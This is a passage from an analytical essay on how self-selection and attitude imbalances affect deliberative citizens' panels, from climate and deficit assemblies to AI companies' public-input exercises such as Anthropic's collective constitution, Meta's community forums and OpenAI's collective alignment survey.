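The starting opinions of the rest of the group influenced participants' later opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or more such results about 9% of the time if the questions were unrelated. The groups' starting opinions also varied enough to make this a reasonable test. On a question that divides people evenly, the share of supporters among eight or nine randomly chosen other members has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so the groups differed from each other as much as a badly skewed panel differs from the public.

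A later experiment produced a different result. On 26 June 2010, AmericaSpeaks, the organisation whose low acceptance rates Jacquet recorded, held meetings in 19 cities on how to reduce the federal deficit. It randomly assigned nearly 3,000 people to tables of about ten. Participants rated six proposals before and after the discussion, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

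The researchers who analysed these answers thought earlier work had paid too little attention to noise, the slight differences in how people answer the same question on different occasions even when their views haven't changed. They therefore used four of the proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich and cuts to social programmes, to estimate each person's underlying position on a left–right scale. They then tested whether the positions of the others at the table affected how each person's position changed.

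People at more conservative tables moved to the right, and people at more liberal tables moved to the left. The effect was large, with β₂ clearly above zero, and it was similar in size for liberals, moderates and conservatives. Like-minded company did not make liberals or conservatives especially extreme, so there was no sign of the polarisation seen in Colorado.

Random error in the survey answers probably explains part of the disagreement with Farrar's team, because it blurs the measure of a group's starting opinion and makes β₂ look smaller than it is. The events also differed in ways that may have given table companions more influence at AmericaSpeaks, where participants spent a whole day on a single subject and most of the proposals fitted neatly on a left–right scale. I find the AmericaSpeaks result somewhat more convincing on whether companions matter, because it uses a better measure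 of opinion. If it is right, discussion on a panel with a surplus of liberals would give everyone an extra push to the left.

### Immigration in Finland, and what the rules contribute

In the spring of 2012, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä ran an experiment in Finland that compared like-minded discussion groups with mixed ones (*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, 2015). They surveyed a random sample to find people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration, invited them to a discussion, and randomly assigned participants to one type of group or the other. They measured opinions before and after the discussion.

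People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, the opposite of what happened to the conservatives in Colorado. Grönlund and colleagues found that participants learned about as much in like-minded groups as in mixed ones.

Starting opinions may still have mattered. If everyone becomes more tolerant by the same amount, a group that started out more restrictive than another will finish more restrictive by the same margin. A lean disappears only if the two groups converge, and growing tolerance in one of them isn't enough to show that they did.

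*Deliberative Distortions* suggests one reason why Colorado was different. It argues that deliberation does not require people to seek consensus, and that making a collective decision may alter the discussion. The Colorado groups did try to reach agreement. People who want a group verdict have a reason to stop voicing doubts that they could keep if they only had to fill in a private questionnaire.

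Balanced briefings probably help too. In a group without opponents, a good briefing still sets out the opponents' case, and experts can answer questions that no member could. Moderators can keep talkative members from crowding out the rest. At the AmericaSpeaks tables, they encouraged everyone to speak and enforced written rules meant to make it safe to disagree.

The clearest test of discussion rules is a later experiment with 187 Finnish speakers on the status of the Swedish language in Finland. The researchers grouped participants with others of the same opinion. Some groups had a facilitator and rules for deliberation, and others talked without either. The groups without rules tended to polarise, while facilitation and rules reduced polarisation. Like-minded groups discussed the same topic in the same country under both conditions, so topic and country can't explain the result.

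This seems to conflict with another of Farrar's results. In the second and third polls, the researchers told some moderators to be active and others to be passive. This made no difference to opinions, and neither did group size or whether members' survey answers were shared with the group. But every group in those polls had a moderator and met as part of a structured event, whereas the Finnish experiment compared discussion with and without structure. A basic structure may be enough, and a more active moderator may add little. J-PAL notes that the American design could not isolate which features mattered.

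Organisers can't easily solve the problem by recruiting people whose opinions are less likely to become more extreme. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) re-examined the Finnish immigration experiment in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* and found that people whose opinions became more extreme had much the same social background, knowledge and emotional make-up as those whose opinions became more moderate.

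### What small groups can't show about a whole panel

All of these experiments varied who sat together at one table or in one room. If a whole panel leans one way, that affects every group, as well as the questions members ask experts in front of everyone. Random assignment within an event can't measure the effect of those questions, because every group hears the same questions and answers.

The participants were also volunteers, and Farrar's were much more likely than the average American to have a degree. If the most committed opponents of a policy never come, random assignment can't seat them at any table, so the experiments can't show what they would have contributed.

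The biggest gap in these experiments is that the researchers set the agenda by deciding which questions everyone would answer. Members of a citizens' assembly often write their own proposals, and they can't vote on a proposal that nobody raises or be persuaded by an argument they never hear. As with Sweden's missing sceptics, a panel of 60 drawn purely by lot would almost always include someone who could raise an objection that 5% of the public shares. But if self-selection halves the share of such people to 2.5%, the chance of having none on the panel rises to 22%.

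To test directly whether starting opinions matter, researchers would draw panels from the same pool, some with an attitude quota and some without, give them all the same speakers and compare their recommendations. They would need many panels, because chance and persuasive individuals can also make two panels disagree.

### Does a lean make outsiders less willing to accept the result?

Public acceptance of a panel is a separate question from whether the panel's lean in opinion changed its conclusions. A survey experiment in Luxembourg shows that a lean can reduce support for a panel before it has concluded anything.

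In 2022 the government there held a climate assembly with 60 members and 40 substitutes. Researchers surveyed the public three times that year, using an online sample with quotas on age, sex, occupation, region and nationality. In the second survey, they briefly told all 2,250 respondents what the assembly was, then randomly assigned them to seven groups of roughly 300 to 350. One group learned nothing more, and each of the others read one true comparison between the members and the public.

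| What the message described | Members | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Upper secondary education at most | 36% | 46% |
| Luxembourg citizenship only | 53% | 53% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Protecting the environment matters more than jobs and economic opportunities | 77% | about half |

The recruiters had matched members on nationality but had set no quota on education. As elsewhere, the largest gaps were in political attitudes.

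Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to accept recommendations from an assembly of this kind, which had not yet made any. The average was 6.2 in the group that read no comparison and 6.3 in the group that read about nationality. No message made a statistically significant difference overall. But the experiment could have missed small effects. Judging by the p-values reported for smaller groups, a true change of a third of a point would have had only about an even chance of being significant.

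The messages did seem to matter to people whose expectations they contradicted. Before the experiment, 44% of respondents said they were willing to accept the results of such assemblies. They became less willing when told that the assembly had too few people with little education, too many government supporters or too many people with pro-climate views. Among the other 56%, who were sceptical or undecided, being told that the assembly's mix of nationalities matched the population's raised average willingness from 5.9 to 6.4.

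These four results, from 12 comparisons, have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. Four or more such results would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But the three results for enthusiasts all use the same comparison group, so if that group happened to be unusually favourable, all three messages would look harmful. The researchers had predicted the direction of these effects, which makes the results more credible, but I would want to see them repeated before relying on them.

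Respondents showed little sign of wanting more people like themselves. Highly educated people who learned that the less educated had too few seats lowered their rating by 0.94 points, while the less educated did not react significantly. On climate, respondents who liked such assemblies but did not share pro-climate views became less accepting when they learned how many members held those views. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation here. This result rests on a small subgroup, but a climate assembly would particularly want to persuade these people.

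The effect was broader in Germann's experiment, described earlier, where even minor biases reduced a panel's legitimacy. However, Germann measured how legitimate a decision-making process seemed, while the Luxembourg researchers asked whether people would accept recommendations from an assembly like the one then under way. People may think less of a process and still accept its results. Kalayci and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that imbalances in demographics and attitudes can reduce legitimacy, but that the effects vary between studies and respondents.

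### Who counts as "someone like me"

Kalayci and colleagues also showed British respondents on Prolific pairs of invented candidates for an assembly and asked which one would better represent them, as someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns. Each profile listed the seven demographic characteristics used in the quota simulation described earlier, plus party, climate concern or both. Each characteristic had a 50% chance of matching the respondent's, so a Green voter saw a candidate from her own party as often as a Labour voter did.

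In the first survey, the respondents from the simulation made five choices for a general assembly, with party shown, and five for a climate assembly, with climate concern shown. In the second survey, 576 other people made ten choices for a climate assembly, with both party and climate concern shown.

The published results allow an estimate of how often people chose the candidate who matched them when the other did not. In the general task, for instance, party alone predicted 63.4% of choices, with ties counted as half right. In half of the pairs, exactly one candidate shared the respondent's party, and the rest were ties. If q is the share of choices in the non-tied pairs that went to the matching candidate, then 0.5q + 0.25 = 0.634, so q is about 77%. A figure of 50% would mean the characteristic made no difference.

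| Characteristic shared by only one candidate | General assembly | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 77% | not shown | 69% |
| Climate concern | not shown | 79% | 65% |
| Age group | 63% | 61% | 58% |
| Gender | 59% | 57% | 53% |

Party and climate concern outweighed every demographic characteristic, including those not in the table, even though the question mentioned background and experiences. Demographics still mattered, especially to young respondents. In the general task, when only one candidate was in their age group, about 71% of respondents aged 16 to 29 chose that candidate. Women also appeared to care more than men about sharing the candidate's gender, though the researchers did not formally test these differences.

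Very concerned respondents strongly preferred very concerned candidates to less concerned ones, but fairly concerned respondents had no comparable objection to candidates more concerned than they were. A climate assembly with too many very concerned members might therefore trouble fairly concerned people less than one would expect from the size of the imbalance.

Choosing one person to represent you is different from judging a whole panel. A Conservative may prefer a Conservative representative and still accept a panel on which Conservatives are a minority, as they are in the country. Similarly, one respondent doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability made someone a better representative for them, but wanted those groups to have a place on the panel. When the second survey asked what other characteristics would help, 27 people suggested qualities such as listening and openness, the most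 common type of suggestion.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would reject a panel with too few of their party's supporters. But it suggests that many people would look first at the panel's party balance, which a table showing the right shares of women, pensioners and graduates leaves out.

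## Panels asked how AI systems should behave

Since 2023, several AI companies have asked groups of ordinary people how AI systems should behave. The main exercises recruited people through survey companies or online, and the organisers usually matched them to the public on characteristics such as age and sex. Participants can still self-select, because people who use AI, enjoy it or worry about it have more reason than others to spend time discussing it.

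Only some of the exercises that asked people how AI systems should behave were deliberative panels. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several Deliberative Polls on AI, most of them with company sponsors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran exercises in which people gave answers without discussing them.

### Anthropic's public constitution

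In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already used a method called Constitutional AI, which trains a language model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, or constitution. Its staff had compiled the existing list, partly from published sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations produced an alternative list from public input and trained a model on it.

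PureSpectrum, a survey company, supplied 1,002 adults who matched the American population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't include race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't track it. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training couldn't implement. Participants didn't discuss the statements, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more considered views.

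The screening questions probably affected the sample more than the missing quota on race did. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. The researchers added this filter because a pilot without it attracted more spam. They assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, since the Pew Research Center found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

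But someone can have heard of ChatGPT without ever reading an article about it or discussing it. The filter gave every place to people who were already paying attention to AI. It's hard to say which way this tilted the answers, since both enthusiasts and worried people follow the news. A match on age and income is no evidence of what the people excluded by the filter think, and they may well have been a majority of the public.

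### The Meta forum and the OpenAI survey

In October 2023 Meta sponsored a weekend of online deliberation about chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in survey panels. A third of them, 5,476 people, said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. In the end 1,545 people took part, which was 39% of those invited and 9% of those interviewed.

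Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. This forum didn't screen out people who knew little about AI. About 40% of the participants had never used a chatbot, but they could learn what they needed to know from the briefing materials and expert sessions. Researchers have more reason to exclude people who have never heard of the subject when a survey includes no briefing.

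OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey designed to compare people's preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They also wrote their own criteria for a good answer, but according to a follow-up post by OpenAI, nobody else saw these, so only the person who wrote each criterion rated it.

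| | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Meta and Stanford forum, 2023 | OpenAI survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment source | PureSpectrum | YouGov's opt-in survey panels | not named in the announcement |
| Size | 1,002 people in the US | 1,545 people in four countries | about 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Characteristics matched | age, gender, income, geography | age, gender and education, plus race in the US, by weighting | no match claimed, but a wide spread of age, gender, race, education and AI use |
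| Screening | recent reading and conversation about generative AI | interest in taking part | ability to read English, among other criteria |
| AI use, trust in AI, party support and civic engagement | not reported | AI use and opinions of AI measured, but no comparison with the public reported; party support and civic engagement not reported | AI use measured |
| Deliberation | no | yes | no |

A "not reported" in the table doesn't mean that a sample leaned. It means that readers can't check.

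### From chatbots to agents

Later exercises have mostly dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated on agents in October 2024, and another 1,033 served as a control group.

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a joint forum for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the 503 participants, from the United States and India, as a representative sample. They were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. The Lab's *People Shaping AI* adds that they became more open to the riskier uses if people could approve an action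 before the agent completed it. The Lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 Deliberative Poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Chance error is large in a group of only 52, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points on a question that divides people evenly.

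The Collective Intelligence Project runs a regular international survey called Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions and vote on each other's ideas. Its ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The organization says this isn't a nationally representative opinion poll, but in the same post it drops that caveat when it refers to "a world in which 36.6% of people agree" that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives.

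*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested, with 746 participants, AI agents that deliberate on AI policy on behalf of individuals, who then don't need to attend. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. Such agents could bring in people who have no free weekends, which was one of the most common reasons for refusal among the Belgians Jacquet interviewed. But they might also skew opinions in a new way. Agents had more influence when instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative, which would favour people who know how to instruct an AI system. People who distrust AI also seem unlikely to let it speak for them.

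### Too many chatbot users

The strongest evidence of a lean comes from the 2023 forum's American participants, 59.5% of whom had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before deliberating. The Pew survey from that March, which Huang and colleagues cite, is titled "Majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT, but few have tried it". Many more people probably tried a chatbot over the next seven months, and the forum's question covered other chatbots too. But even if 30% of Americans had used one by October, users would have been 3.4 times as likely as non-users to end up in the forum.

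Chang and colleagues had already weighted their results on age, gender, education and race, so an excess of young people or graduates doesn't explain the surplus of chatbot users. The surplus seems to occur within demographic groups, like the surplus of volunteers in Pew's telephone survey.

Interest in AI may not be the main reason for the surplus of chatbot users. According to Chang and colleagues, YouGov asked people whether they would like to join "a series of online deliberative discussions", which sounds more like a test of willingness to talk on video than of interest in AI. People who sign up to answer online surveys may also be more willing than others to try new software. The organisers could distinguish these explanations if all 16,344 people in the first survey answered the question about chatbots. The surplus came from YouGov's panels if the 10,868 people who weren't interested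 in the forum used chatbots as often as those who were, and from the invitation if they used chatbots much less.

Chatbot users also wanted different rules from non-users. In the United States, users' support was about 20 percentage points higher for humanlike chatbots, and 20 to 30 points higher for letting people use chatbots in any way they liked, including for romance. If the share of users in the forum was 30 points too high, the earlier calculation for a surplus of volunteers implies that these gaps made overall support six to nine points too high. Deliberation narrowed the American gaps only slightly, so most of this error would have remained at the end. It could turn a minority into a majority on a close question, though many of the forum's questions weren't close.

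Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and say the results apply to each country's general population. Part of their evidence is that the control group had similar opinions to the participants before the event. But the control group also consisted of YouGov members who had said they were interested. If people interested in the forum also tended to like new technology, both groups would lean the same way and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The control group in America in One Room was a better check, because it represented everyone the organisers had sampled.

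In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 ratings. In the other three countries combined, they differed on six of 108, about what chance alone would produce. The German participants were warier than the controls of romantic chatbots, chatbots that seem human without telling the user, and chatbots that use people's online activity. Most of the German differences were less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. They suggest that cautious people were somewhat keener to attend than others who had expressed interest. Self-selection can therefore favour permissive views at one stage of recruitment and cautious views at the next.

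Weighting can also rely on very few people. Only 26 of the Brazilian participants (7.7%) had no more than primary education, but this group makes up 21.7% in the weighted comparison with the control group. If the weights account for the difference, 26 people who were willing and able to spend a weekend in online discussions counted for more than a fifth of the Brazilian sample.

### When half the public becomes 60% of the panel

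Suppose a company is considering a rule that its assistant must never act as a romantic partner. Half the public supports the rule, and so does half of every demographic group. The company draws a panel that matches the census perfectly and will adopt the rule if 60% of the panel agrees.

If supporters are r times as willing to take part as opponents of the same age, sex and education, their expected share of the panel is

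$$\frac{0.5\,r}{0.5\,r + 0.5} = \frac{r}{r+1}$$

With r = 1.5, the expected share of supporters is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. For example, if the company invites 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents, and 3% of supporters and 2% of opponents accept, the pool contains 150 supporters and 100 opponents. With r = 2, the expected share is 2/3, or about 67%. The quotas don't help because the same ratio applies inside every group, which is the situation the covariance formula describes.

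On a panel of 100 drawn without self-selection, the rule would reach 60% by chance about 3% of the time. It would pass 54% of the time at r = 1.5 and about 93% of the time at r = 2. With 1,000 members and r = 2, it would almost always pass. A ratio of 1.5 is not extreme, since people who gave protecting the environment the highest rating were about 2.5 times as likely as others to join the French climate convention.

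Anthropic's exercise used a different test, which requires agreement across opinion groups. Software first sorted participants into groups according to how they voted on all the statements, and found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a score for group-aware consensus:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a member of group g agrees with statement s, and ∏ means that the groups' probabilities are multiplied together. A statement scores zero if everyone in one group supports it and nobody in the other does, however large the first group is. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which put the effective threshold at 0.723.

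*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* understates the protection for minorities when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A bare majority would fall far short, because with two groups, a score of 0.723 requires at least 72% agreement in each, or 85% in each if both groups agree equally.

Now suppose that half the public in the example are AI enthusiasts and half are wary of AI. Among the enthusiasts, 20% support the ban on romance, and in the wary group, 80% do. Overall support is still 50%.

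| | No self-selection | Supporters 1.5 times as willing | Supporters twice as willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among wary members | 80% | 86% | 89% |
| Support among enthusiasts | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| Support on the whole panel | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Under the 60% rule, the ban passes because of self-selection. If the company also required 60% support within each opinion group, the ban would fail in all three columns, because most enthusiasts oppose it. It would also fall far short of Anthropic's threshold.

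The score works especially well when willingness to take part depends only on people's opinion group. If wary people are twice as willing as enthusiasts, whatever they think of the ban, they get two thirds of the seats and overall support rises to 60%. The score stays at 0.16 because it ignores the size of the groups. It corrects for self-selection between opinion groups, as a quota does for demographic groups, but neither can correct for self-selection within a group.

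For example, suppose half of each opinion group supports a rule, and supporters are 1.5 times as willing as opponents to take part. Support among panelists is then expected to reach 60% in both groups, so the rule can pass a 60% test in each although only half the public wants it. Its score would be 0.36, which is still too low to pass Anthropic's threshold. The high threshold blocks the rule, not the division into groups. Supporters would have to be between five and six times as willing as opponents to take part for the rule to pass.

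Two problems remain. The software finds groups among the people who take part, so a group that stays away has no veto. If nearly all the enthusiasts refused to take part, the software might instead divide the wary people into two groups that both supported the ban. The requirement also blocks some rules that most of the public wants, as a supermajority requirement does. When a proposed rule fails, the company's staff normally decide what the assistant does, so a stricter requirement leaves more decisions to them.

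### Opinions that change, in countries that differ

A lean is harder to measure on AI than on the climate or voting reform, partly because people's experience of AI is changing quickly. At Meta's 2023 forum, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points from the first questionnaire to the last, and Chang and colleagues say that many tried one after receiving their invitation. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points. Opinion has also been changing outside such forums. In the commentary *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) says that American anxiety about AI has intensified since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

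A benchmark for AI use or concern can therefore go out of date within months. Climate Assembly UK could set its quota on climate concern from a poll taken the year before, but a target for chatbot use that old might be badly wrong. This strengthens the French objection that attitude quotas lack a reliable source, though even an old benchmark helps if it is closer to the population's current views and habits than the volunteers are.

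People may also self-select less on the details of a new question. Most people have probably never considered whether a chatbot should cite national or international organisations, so their view on it can't have affected their decision to take part. The same was true of voting systems in British Columbia. General attitudes, such as liking or fearing AI, are more likely to affect who takes part, and they can then influence what participants think about the details.

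Another difficulty is deciding which public a panel should match. A British climate assembly should clearly match the British public, but people in many countries use the same AI models. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, and every participant had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and its other entry criteria introduced selection bias.

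The mix of countries can affect the result as much as self-selection does. Before the 2023 forum, 78% of the Brazilian participants thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 50% of the Americans. In a combined sample of those two countries, cutting the Americans' share from a half to a quarter would raise the overall figure by seven points even if nobody changed their mind. Chang and colleagues avoid this by treating the forum as four separate deliberations. A company that wants one set of defaults for all its users still has to decide how much weight to give each country, because no quota can determine those weights.

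### A sponsor that uses the result

A local council also sponsors its climate assembly and uses the recommendations, but voters can remove the councillors. Users of an AI product can stop using it, which gives them some influence but no vote on its rules.

AI companies can shape these exercises at several points. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers that people ranked. Its internal reviewers then accepted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. This doesn't mean that either company manipulated the outcome. Stanford ran Meta's forum, and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials. But even a perfectly balanced panel can't correct for questions left off its agenda.

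The sponsor's name may also influence who comes. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than industry or the federal government to set limits on AI. People who distrust a company have less reason to accept its invitation, much as some Trump supporters may have refused pollsters in 2020. If they decline, the people with the strongest objections would be missing from every demographic group on the panel, and the company could mistake their absence for approval.

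In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a global citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would remove one reason to refuse to take part and let the assembly consider questions that a company would rather avoid. Independence alone wouldn't make people who are bored or frightened by AI more willing to give up their time. A company that commissions a panel can change its own product the next month, but an independent assembly would need some way to make companies act on its conclusions.

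### The case for asking an imperfect panel

AI companies and their partners can reply that, without an imperfect panel, their own staff would usually decide how AI should behave. OpenAI argues that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as one way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. Broxmeyer (2024) writes for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that publishing the forums' results lets other companies, researchers and governments benefit too.

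The argument also rests on a principle, which Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, an article from the centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, states as the right of people affected by a policy to have a say in it. Waiting for a perfect sample also has a drawback. Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that companies are already deploying agents, so somebody is in effect making these decisions now.

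Employees of an AI company are not a balanced sample either, since almost all of them use AI and they have chosen to build it for a living. A panel on which 60% of members have used a chatbot is closer to the American public of 2023 than those employees are.

Anthropic's exercise gives some evidence that outsiders contribute something. Only about half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the company's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution performed about as well in tests of language and mathematics as the model trained on the company's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Huang and colleagues used the same training data and settings for both models, so the constitutions most likely caused the difference in bias.

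A panel can produce good suggestions without being representative. One person who thinks of accessibility is enough to put it on the list, even if people like her are overrepresented. But the percentage of participants who hold an opinion depends on who took part, so the 2023 forum is more reliable as a source of arguments about romantic chatbots than as a measure of how many Americans want to allow them.

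A panel can also do worse than staff on particular questions. OpenAI notes that its participants judged answers in isolation and might, for instance, favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. Staff who know about such risks have good reason not to follow the rankings automatically. Chatbot users may also be more permissive than the public, as they were in the American part of Meta's forum. If so, a panel with too many of them would be more likely to make this mistake.

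The developers' argument makes a convincing case for consulting members of the public as well as staff, but it doesn't justify saying that the public has approved a rule. Huang and colleagues recognise the danger of invoking democratic legitimacy, and say they try not to claim that their participants represent the will of the American public as a whole. A company that cites "a representative sample" to support a product decision is making a stronger claim, and a table of ages and genders isn't enough to support it. If the company also asked everyone at recruitment whether they used AI and what they thought of it, and published the answers of both those who declined and those who took part, readers could judge the claim.
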